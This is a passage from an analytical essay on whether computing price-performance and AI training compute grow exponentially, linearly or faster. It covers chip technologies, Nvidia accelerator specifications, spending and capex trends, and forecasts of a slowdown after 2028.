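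Tuomi miscalculated how quickly computer prices halved. Economists adjust these prices for quality by estimating what buyers pay for extra speed or memory. Most of the studies Tuomi collected found that adjusted prices fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year, which he converts to halving times of 45 and 32 months. Those are the doubling times of a quantity that rises by 20 or 30 per cent a year. A price that falls by 20 per cent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30 per cent halves in 23. The error matters most for the late 1990s, when desktop prices fell by 41 per cent a year, according to one study. Tuomi calls this a halving every 24 months, but it is one every 16 months, which is faster than the 18-month rule he was rejecting.

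Another study he cites, for nearly the same years, found a fall of only 17 per cent a year, or a halving every 45 months. So he is still right on the more modest point that economists could not agree on how fast the price of computing was falling. Over a decade, computing becomes about 180 times cheaper if its price halves every 16 months, but only about 6 times cheaper if it halves every 45 months.

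Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two computers he had used could never have existed. The first, at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and ran 250,000 instructions per second. The second, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran a billion. If the first cost $3 million, speed per dollar rose 6-million-fold in about 36 years, doubling every 19 months. That is impressive, but comparing two machines can't show whether growth between them was steady.

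Tuomi had not said that growth was linear. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post written with Luke Muehlhauser, Rieber says that Tuomi used the word "exponential" strictly, while Kurzweil used it much more loosely. Rieber and Muehlhauser found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, but some other trends were not. The capacity of DRAM chips, for example, quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard drives stopped getting steadily cheaper after floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011. Kurzweil's claim in a later book that "every aspect" of information technology grows exponentially is therefore false in the strict sense, though his narrower claim about price-performance holds up better.

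### Is growth faster than exponential?

Kurzweil also made the stronger claim that the percentage growth rate was itself rising, because his 49 machines formed an upward curve on a logarithmic plot. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years from then until 1966, and one year by 2001. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for information technology, also describes an acceleration, but from a much slower start. It puts the doubling time at seven years before transistors, 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and one year after that.

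Kurzweil's model of this acceleration has three quantities: computing power per dollar V, knowledge of how to build computers W, and spending on computation N. He assumes that V is proportional to W. If knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, then

dW/dt = k × W,

where k is a constant, and both W and V grow exponentially. He then adds spending, which grows exponentially too:

dW/dt = k × N × W.

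The growth rate of V is now k × N, which rises exponentially, so V follows what he calls a double exponential. (In the solution printed in his essay, the exponent grows only with the square of time, so V grows faster than exponentially but not double exponentially.) All of the acceleration comes from N, so if spending levelled off, V would return to ordinary exponential growth.

The first step also relies on the strong assumption that twice the computing power produces new knowledge twice as fast. If it produced knowledge only 1.4 times as fast, W would grow roughly with the square of time, and its percentage growth rate would keep falling.

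The model also doesn't explain the curve that Kurzweil drew through his data, though the curve itself may describe the data. On that curve, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the twentieth century. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending on computation, so spending should also have risen only 3.4-fold. Spending actually rose far more than that, because there was hardly a computing industry in 1900.

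In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran a more careful test on six series covering storage, bandwidth and computing speed, both in total and per dollar. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. Using only the machines that set a new record, they rejected a plain exponential in all six cases and found that doubling times had shortened. But they could not tell which kind of acceleration fitted best. One candidate was a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, which is physically impossible, so such growth would have to break down before then. Kurzweil's double exponential came third in what they call a very close race, while two ordinary exponentials joined at a break fitted slightly better in most cases.

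The last possibility matters because a single break would not show that growth keeps accelerating. Nagy and colleagues mention the economist William Nordhaus, who found a major break around the Second World War, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. Growth might have continued at a faster but roughly constant rate since then. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites eleven studies that support constant long-run rates, including later work by Nagy and by Farmer. The series that Nagy and colleagues used also came from a compilation published in 2006, so they end at about the time clock speeds stalled.

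Recent chips are a fairly good test of Kurzweil's curve, which implies a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2025. Epoch AI found that the price-performance of graphics processors (GPUs) doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, and even its faster recent estimates for AI chips are well over a year. Growth has continued without the acceleration that Kurzweil described.

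### Nanosheets and stacked transistors

Chip makers have several ways to pack in more transistors without printing much finer lines. The nanosheet transistor, which TSMC introduced at its 2 nm node (N2), replaces the upright fin with a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets. The gate touches a fin on three sides but surrounds each sheet. This gives it better control over the channel, so less current leaks when the transistor is off and the manufacturer can make the channel shorter. Several stacked sheets also carry more current than one without taking up more of the chip. The design mainly improves speed and power use, which helps explain why N2 improved density by only about 15 per cent.

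A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) saves more area. Logic circuits use transistors in pairs, an n-type that conducts when the gate voltage is high and a p-type that conducts when it is low. In today's chips the two sit side by side with a gap between them. A CFET stacks one above the other. At best, this could halve the pair's area, but the lower transistor still needs its own electrical connections, which take up some of the space saved.

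The Belgian research centre imec, where the big chip companies test future manufacturing methods, expects CFETs to become practical at the 0.7 nm node. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that imec now gives more weight to the size of a cell, the standard block from which designers build logic circuits. Other press reports date the 0.3 nm node to 2040 rather than 2038, but the two-year difference matters less than the uncertainty about what the name will mean. If node names were still lengths, going from 2 nm to 0.3 nm would raise density 44-fold. At the recent pace there is time for about five nodes by 2038. The total gain would be 2-fold if each raised density by 15 per cent, as N2 did, or 3.7-fold if each raised it by 30 per cent, as N3E did. CFETs could add one large gain to that. The roadmap is good evidence that engineers have plans for the 2030s,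 but its node names don't imply that density will double every two years.

### Chip stacking and chiplets

Manufacturers can also bond finished chips on top of one another and connect them with vertical wires. AMD sells processors with an extra layer of SRAM attached this way. Stacking fits more transistors into the same footprint, although each layer still comes from its own wafer. As with the stacked DRAM beside AI chips, it also makes room for more connections, and the shorter distances save energy.

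Chiplets are small chips that share a package and do the work of one large chip. Their main benefit is higher yield. Suppose a wafer has one defect per ten square centimetres, scattered at random. A chip of 800 square millimetres then has a 45 per cent chance of having no defects, and a chip of 200 square millimetres has an 82 per cent chance. If a company tests the small chips first and joins four good ones, it needs about 45 per cent less silicon per working product, though assembly costs offset part of that saving. Chiplets also let designers put SRAM on an older, cheaper node and build processors larger than the roughly 850 square millimetres that a lithography machine can expose at once. Tuomi points out that Moore's 1965 article already suggested that it might be cheaper to build large systems from separately packaged smaller parts.

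### How AI chips outran transistor density

Accelerators are chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI. The most common are GPUs, which Nvidia originally designed for video games. An ordinary processor has to run all kinds of programs quickly, so it uses much of its area and energy to control which operations run next. AI models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, repeating the same few steps billions of times, so a designer can replace much of the control circuitry with arithmetic units.

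Matrix hardware saves further energy by doing more arithmetic with each instruction. Fetching and decoding an instruction can use many times more energy than the multiplication it calls for. Nvidia's tensor cores, which appeared in 2017, carry out 64 multiplications and additions at a time on small blocks of numbers.

AI models tolerate rounding errors well, so developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, 8-bit and sometimes 4-bit ones. Halving the number of bits halves the memory bandwidth each number needs and shrinks a multiplier circuit to about a quarter of its area, since the area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

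Nvidia's published specifications show how much of the gain in speed came from design and how much from extra transistors. All speeds below are for 16-bit numbers, so they exclude the gains from shorter number formats.

| Chip | Year | Transistors (billions) | Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Speed per billion transistors | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15 | 21 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
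| V100 | 2017 | 21 | 125 | 5.9 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54 | 312 | 5.8 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 989 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 | 2,250 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The speed of Nvidia's processors rose about 100-fold in eight years, because the number of transistors rose 14-fold and speed per transistor rose 8-fold. An 8-fold gain is three doublings, and more than half of it came in the single year when Nvidia added tensor cores. Between 2017 and 2024, speed per transistor didn't quite double, while the number of transistors rose 10-fold, partly because the B200 joins two large chips in one package. Power per package rose from 300 to 1,000 watts. So even at Nvidia, growth since 2017 has depended mainly on using more silicon.

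### Current rates for speed, price and energy

Estimates of the trend differ mainly because they count different things. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the 16-bit speed of AI hardware has grown 36 per cent a year. Shorter number formats and tensor cores added further gains. An earlier study by Su and colleagues, which Epoch AI cites, found that GPU speed doubled every 2.4 years between 2006 and 2017. The two rates are very similar, which again suggests steady exponential growth rather than acceleration.

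Price-performance since 2023 looks better. Epoch AI averages the performance per dollar of AI chips, giving more weight to chips that buyers spent more on. After adjusting for inflation, it finds that this average grew about 49 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The performance measure, which comes from US export rules, multiplies the number of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip doesn't score higher just by doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

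For energy efficiency, Epoch AI's estimate from 2024 is that leading AI chips did about 40 per cent more computation per joule each year.

| Measure | Doubling time | Gain in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPU speed per dollar, 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 16-fold |
| 16-bit speed per AI chip | 2.3 years | about 20-fold |
| Computation per joule, leading AI chips | 2.0 years | about 30-fold |
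| AI chip performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | about 55-fold |

The last row covers only three years and mostly one supplier. Nvidia charges several times what its chips cost to make, so it can put twice as much silicon in a package without doubling the price. A company cannot keep giving up margin this way indefinitely. The last row's rate, the fastest in the table, is therefore the least safe to extrapolate.

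None of the price series covers the full cost of computing. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, counts only the purchase price and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. If efficiency improves more slowly than purchase price, those costs make up a growing share of the total. Tuomi's complaint about shifting definitions also applies to long charts, which are hard to read when what they count changes. In one popular update of Kurzweil's chart, the seven most recent machines are all Nvidia GPUs, which are much faster than ordinary processors at parallel arithmetic but can't run most everyday programs by themselves.

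### Huang's law

In 2018 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's GPUs were 25 times as fast as five years earlier, compared with the 10-fold gain expected under Moore's law. He credited improvements across the whole system, including software, memory and the links between chips. Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal later gave the name "Huang's law" to the claim that the AI performance of GPUs more than doubles every two years.

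One of Huang's examples was AlexNet, an image-recognition model. Its developers had trained it in six days on two of Nvidia's gaming GPUs, and a new Nvidia server could do it in 18 minutes, 480 times as fast. The server contained 16 GPUs, so the gain per chip was about 60-fold. It also cost $399,000, while the two older cards had sold for about $500 each. Even if the rest of the original computer cost another $1,000, training speed per dollar had only a little more than doubled. AlexNet was too small to make good use of such a large server, so this comparison understates the newer machine's advantage. Huang also used the example to illustrate speed rather than value for money.

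The journalist Joel Hruska objected in 2020 that there was no such law, because Nvidia's gains rested on improvements in manufacturing and had not lasted long enough to establish a trend. He was partly right about manufacturing. In 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a 1,000-fold gain over about ten years in the speed at which a single GPU runs AI models. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter numbers, 12.5 to more complex instructions such as those for tensor cores, 2 to skipping zeros in the model, and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. The last factor probably understates manufacturing's contribution, because the new arithmetic units needed transistors, and the number of transistors on Nvidia's largest chips rose more than 10-fold over the same period.

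### Gains that repeat and gains that come once

Dally's figures are useful for estimating how fast growth would be without the gains that can't recur. Shorter numbers and skipped zeros account for a factor of 32. Without them, the 1,000-fold gain becomes 31-fold, and the doubling time goes from one year to two. Removing the gain from complex instructions as well leaves only a factor of 2.5, which is a doubling every 7.6 years. The true doubling time for a mature accelerator is probably between two and 7.6 years, since designers will find some new improvements and manufacturing contributed more than Dally estimates.

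The gains from using shorter numbers will run out first. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 doubles the speed twice at best, equal to four years of growth at a two-year doubling time. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and models already need extra scaling factors to keep their accuracy. Two more halvings would reach a single bit, the minimum.

Matrix hardware has a similar limit. Once a chip spends most of its energy on arithmetic and moving data, it has little overhead left to remove. If instructions still take a fifth of the energy, eliminating them would let the chip do at most 25 per cent more work for the same power. Chiplets can't raise yield above 100 per cent, and a CFET can stack a pair of transistors only once, though companies could later try stacks of three or four.

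Adding layers, by contrast, has no obvious stopping point, but it does much less for price-performance. To double the number of transistors every two years by bonding chips together, a manufacturer would need 32 layers after ten years. Those layers require 32 times as much processed wafer, plus the cost of bonding, so each transistor costs at least as much as before unless wafers get cheaper. The layers also share the same outer surface, so the heat that must escape through it rises with their number. At constant power density, the number of active layers can double only as often as the energy per operation halves. The pace of stacking therefore depends on energy efficiency, which has recently improved at a reasonable rate but more slowly than in the twentieth century.

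Layers cost less in flash memory, whose makers deposit hundreds of thin films and then etch holes through the whole stack at once. One expensive step therefore creates memory cells in every layer, and the price per bit has fallen a great deal. Logic is harder to build this way, partly because of heat. Only a small part of a flash chip is active at any moment, whereas an AI chip keeps most of its arithmetic units busy. Making good transistors also normally requires temperatures that would damage the metal wires in the layer below. If engineers solve both problems, stacking could lower the cost of computation repeatedly, much as shrinking transistors once did.

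## The case that growth now depends on spending and will slow with it

The computation used to train leading AI models has grown much faster than chips have improved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth at 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold a year, training compute grows about 6-billion-fold in 15 years, whereas a quantity that doubles every two years grows only 180-fold. Companies made up most of the difference by buying more chips. People who expect a slowdown argue that spending can't keep growing this fast, and that once its growth stops, computing for AI will grow little faster than price-performance.

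### How much of the growth money has bought

The compute of a training run is

C = M × P × U × t,

where M is the money spent on the hardware, P the hardware's peak speed per dollar, U the share of that peak the run achieves, and t the length of the run in seconds. If U and t stay the same, the growth factor of C is the growth factor of M times that of P.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6. If price-performance improves by 40 per cent a year, other factors must account for the remaining 3.6-fold growth. Because the factors multiply, we compare them using logarithms, and price-performance accounts for about a fifth of the growth (log 1.4 / log 5 = 0.21). Estimates of the price-performance trend range from 32 to 49 per cent a year, which would put its share between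 17 and 25 per cent.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong forum post by Vladimir Nesov (2025), does a similar calculation for the machines. A training system of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips cost $4–5 billion in 2024. The system planned for 2026 at Abilene, Texas, would cost $22–28 billion and run about 11 times as fast. On these figures, cost rises 2.35-fold a year and performance per dollar rises 1.42-fold.

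Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This fits well with capital expenditure (capex) by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, which has grown about 70 per cent a year, since 1.7 times 1.49 is about 2.5.

| What grew | Growth per year | From price-performance | From everything else | Share from price-performance |
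|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs since 2020 | 5-fold | 1.4 | 3.6 | 21% |
| Largest training systems, 2024–2026 | 3.3-fold | 1.4 | 2.35 | 29% |
| New AI capacity worldwide since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 1.7 | 43% |

"Everything else" in the first row includes longer runs and runs that use more of a company's existing chips, so it overstates what new money contributed. The 5-fold rate is also uncertain for recent years, because companies now disclose little about their training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an interval of 1.5- to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024.

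### The leading labs are taking a larger share of the world's chips

Training runs could grow faster than the world's supply of chips because a few companies took a growing share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than its electricity use, about 4-fold a year, because its newer chips did more per watt. The world's total AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025.

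Growth of this kind has a ceiling, since no company can use more chips than exist. If two labs together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing and grow theirs 4-fold a year while the world's total grows 3-fold, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they will get there in three. After that, their computing can grow only as fast as the world's.

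Keeping up 4-fold growth from then on would require capex to nearly triple every year. Epoch AI suggests starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, a little under 1 per cent of world output. Two more years at that pace would take capex to about $8 trillion, more than 7 per cent of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

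### Edelman and Ho on lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, expected growth to slow well before it used up the world's chips or money. Their argument starts with the uncertainty of returns on AI investment. The economic model GATE implies that the best policy today would be to invest $25 trillion in AI, a result they call dubious. No investor would commit that much without knowing what a larger AI model will earn. Investors are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next one.

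Each of these rounds takes at least as long as the lead time, the time between planning a project and having the finished model in use. Edelman and Ho estimate that larger projects take longer because they run into slower kinds of construction:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
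| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment rises about 10,000-fold and lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Edelman and Ho calculate that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

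Their article doesn't show how one extra year per tenfold increase adds up to a five-year delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 factors of ten, so the last project would take only 1.8 years longer than today's. The delay is larger if each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose the company grows 2.2-fold in each step and a step now takes a year. Each step then takes 0.34 years longer than the previous one. The first step adds 0.34 years of delay, the second adds 0.68, and after five steps the total is 0.34 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or about five years.

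This reproduces Edelman and Ho's result, but it assumes small steps, while their argument about investors describes tenfold ones. With two steps of about 8-fold, the same rule gives a delay of less than three years. In one place they also mention eight months per tenfold increase, rather than a year, and they think four months is plausible. With small steps, those figures give delays of 3.4 and 1.7 years. The direction of the effect seems right, but the date of 2035 is little more than an illustration.

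Companies can also shorten lead times or overlap them. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. A developer can apply for permits before it has the money, and begin a second building before the first earns anything. A lab can also rent a data centre that someone else started years earlier. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 from xAI.

So far the labs' spending has sped up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. This is evidence against a slowdown as early as 2026, but not a full test, because the longest lead times in the table apply to investments of $300 billion.

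Edelman and Ho allowed for one more delay before any slowdown in a lab's total compute reaches training, because the lab can give training a larger share of that total. They thought this could keep training compute growing 5-fold a year for another one to two years. Epoch AI has estimated that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI's power demand, so training's share can triple at most.

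### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov bases his argument on the rising cost of training systems. If a system costs about $25 billion in 2026 and that cost multiplies by 2.35 each year, it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He doubts that anyone will pay that much unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

If spending on the largest system stops rising, its speed will grow only as fast as price-performance, by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 3.55. That is 3.7 times slower on a logarithmic scale. At a factor of 3.55 a year, the speed of the largest systems would rise about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. If growth then slowed to a factor of 1.4 a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years, until about 2050.

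One reader, commenting on the post, broke the growth down by chip supply instead of money. He multiplied the annual growth in speed per square millimetre of chip (1.35-fold), in the area of AI chips produced (1.65-fold) and in the share of them used in the largest run (1.5-fold), which gives about 3.3-fold a year. After a slowdown, he expected 1.2-fold from better chips and 1.3-fold from higher production, or 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

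Falling profit margins could account for only a little of the difference. According to a reply in the same discussion, removing all avoidable margin on chips would cut the cost of a system by at most 60 per cent. That equals less than three years of growth at 1.4-fold a year, and the cut can happen only once.

Nesov adds that larger runs will not have enough text to learn from. Compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of text, and developers get the best results when they increase both together. The text a run needs therefore grows with the square root of its compute. Many models are now sparse, meaning they use only a small part of the network for each word. Nesov estimates that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for such a model could use 400 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the $140 billion system could perform, would need 1,400 trillion.

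Developers have recently disclosed training sets of 36 to 40 trillion tokens. Training on the same text about five times works nearly as well as training on five times as much distinct text, but further repetition helps less and less. Video or AI-generated text might provide the additional data needed. If they don't, the case for paying for a $770 billion system gets weaker.

Nesov's spending path has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI put the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion, more than Nesov's figure for 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, the same rate as in the table above. But a trend that holds until 2026 is weak evidence about whether growth will slow after 2028. CSET made a similar prediction in 2022, arguing that rising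 costs would soon slow the growth of training compute.

### Ord on smaller gains from more compute

The philosopher Toby Ord is often cited alongside Nesov, but he makes a different claim. In *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026), he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in the gains that AI models get from extra compute, but he doesn't predict that companies will buy less of it.

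AI developers now use extra compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text; reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks with checkable answers; and inference, in which the finished model computes for longer before it answers. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the total, so a developer could increase it tenfold without raising the total cost much. Once it takes as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run more than five times as expensive.

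In early 2026, Ord thought that about one tenfold increase remained before that point. A second was affordable, because OpenAI had already spent about ten times more on pre-training GPT-4.5. Longer inference has a similar problem, since the user pays for it with every answer. Ord expects scaling to matter perhaps half as much as before, but allows that developers may find a new way to use compute that restarts the process.

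If Ord is right, Nesov's slowdown becomes more likely, because investors have less reason to pay for the next tenfold increase when it improves the product less. However, revenue could still grow faster than measured ability, because a somewhat better model can be worth much more to customers if it is the first that can do a whole job unsupervised. The evidence from 2026 supports this counterargument, at least for now.

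### Power, chips, data and latency up to 2030

Even with unlimited money, companies might not be able to build what they want. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year. For comparison, mobile phone adoption grew 2-fold a year at its fastest, and solar capacity 1.5-fold. The study considered constraints from electric power, chip manufacturing, data supply, and the "latency wall". Training consists of many steps that must happen in sequence, and each needs some minimum time for signals to pass through the model and between chips. Adding chips can't shorten that time, which limits how much computing fits into a run of a few months.

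Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so reaching that size would take a 400-fold increase, or a little over four years of growth at 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, also judged the trend feasible and named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown. Both studies assess whether this growth is possible, so they don't contradict Nesov, who doubts that anyone will pay for it.

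Power looks difficult but manageable on these projections. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an extrapolation in which the leading system of June 2030 has 2 million chips, costs $200 billion and draws 9 GW, about eight times the 1.1 GW that New Carlisle draws. The $200 billion estimate may be too low, because Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* now puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that rate, 9 GW would cost about $340 billion, still less than half of Nesov's figure for 2030.

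Memory has been a tighter limit than processors. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked DRAM, and by advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. HBM's share of an AI chip's component costs rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent. Only three companies supply most of the world's DRAM, and *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (NewKerala, 2026) reports that analysts at the bank Jefferies think shortages have given these companies unprecedented power over prices.

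Such a shortage also raises costs, so part of the increase in spending goes to higher memory prices instead of more computing. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. Demand is evidently growing faster than supply, which would be surprising if customers were losing interest.

### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

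The best evidence against an early slowdown is how much companies are spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capex by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their combined plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to more than $720 billion in July, and have since stayed about the same. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity, a small example of the lead-time problems Edelman and Ho describe.

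Analysts didn't foresee the increase. Their consensus forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*).

The labs' revenue has grown faster still. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's passed $25 billion in February. Anthropic now spends almost $40 billion a year on compute, and its revenue is large enough to cover much of that. But if its compute spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach about $160 billion a year after one year and $640 billion after two.

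The hyperscalers' cash has not kept up with their spending. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle and found that capex was growing 70 per cent a year, while operating cash flow, the cash that a business generates before investment, was growing 23 per cent. At those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Of the big four, only Microsoft did not. Epoch AI's trends had put that point in early 2027 for Google's parent, Alphabet, and late 2027 for Meta, so the shortfall came sooner than expected, though a single quarter can be unusual. The four companies lost $900 billion in market value after the results.

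From now on, capex can grow fast only with outside money. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Alphabet plans to raise another $85 billion and Meta another $95 billion. If lenders and shareholders refused to provide more, capex could grow only about as fast as operating cash flow, roughly 23 per cent a year.

Lenders haven't yet refused to finance this spending. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic could announce a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, covers most of the losses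 on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and carries 8.5 per cent interest instead of 5.75 per cent. A further $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres, with partial support from Google.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for projects of this size. Broadcom and two investment firms want to extend the scheme to more than 20 GW by 2028, which would cost about $760 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. But the scheme depends on guarantees from a few suppliers, who would all face losses at once if demand for AI fell. Google, one of the guarantors, is already spending more cash than it earns.

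### What remains if spending stops rising

Growth in computing can slow even if spending doesn't fall. Growth in new AI capacity has already slowed once, from about 6-fold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since, while companies spent more on AI every year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but can't distinguish them from a lull between generations of chips.

The 2023 surge also shows that total capex can be a misleading measure of AI spending. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, hyperscalers spent $154 billion in 2023, slightly less than the $159 billion they spent in 2022. They must have bought AI chips with money that would once have gone to other equipment, and they can't redirect the same money again.

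If annual spending became constant, each year's chip purchases would still provide about 1.4 times as much computing power as the previous year's. The world's stock of computing would at first grow faster than that, because recent purchases make up most of it. If purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year and nobody scraps old chips, last year's purchases are 60 per cent of the stock. The table shows how fast the stock would grow after a change in spending, with price-performance still improving 1.4-fold a year.

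| Years after the change | Spending keeps rising 79% a year | Spending rises 30% a year | Spending constant | Spending halves, then constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2.5 | × 2.1 | × 1.8 | × 1.4 |
| 2 | × 2.5 | × 2.0 | × 1.6 | × 1.4 |
| 3 | × 2.5 | × 1.9 | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
| 4 | × 2.5 | × 1.9 | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
| Total over four years | × 39 | × 14 | × 7 | × 4 |

Even if spending halved, the stock of computing power would quadruple in four years, about the pace of Moore's law. A spending freeze would slow growth in the largest training system sooner than growth in the stock. If a company spends the same amount on each new system, its largest system grows only 1.4-fold a year from the first year, unless the company devotes a larger share of its older chips to training.

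Analysts now expect something close to the constant case. Vanguard reports a consensus forecast that hyperscaler capex will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, companies would add about 6 times as much capacity in 2030 as in 2026, compared with 39 times as much on the current trend. However, analysts' forecasts for 2026 were much too low, and their figures for later years may reflect little more than a habit of assuming that booms level off. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out how slower compute growth would change forecasts of AI.

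The 1.4-fold figure may be too high once spending stops rising. Chip makers fund research and new factories from sales, and a growing share of those sales comes from AI chips. If AI chip sales levelled off, research budgets might level off too, while each further improvement became more expensive. But customers with a fixed budget would bargain harder, and competition could reduce the large margins on AI chips. Price-performance might therefore improve quickly for a few years after spending levelled off, then more slowly.

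## The case that technological progress is linear, and what a linear future would look like

Even if spending on AI stopped rising, price-performance could keep improving by a constant percentage each year. Some economists doubt that technology improves this way and think it advances by roughly equal amounts each year instead. The evidence for this comes mainly from the productivity of whole economies, where it is surprisingly strong. It is much weaker for computing, which grew exponentially while productivity grew linearly.

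### Philippon's additive growth

Economists measure technology mainly through total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent. If capital has a weight of one third and labour two thirds, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for 0.67, which leaves 1.33 for TFP.

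Growth theory has assumed since the 1950s that TFP rises exponentially:

A(t + τ) = A(t) × e^(gτ),

where A is the level of TFP, τ the number of years ahead and g a constant growth rate. The economist Thomas Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, proposed a line instead:

A(t + τ) = A(t) + bτ,

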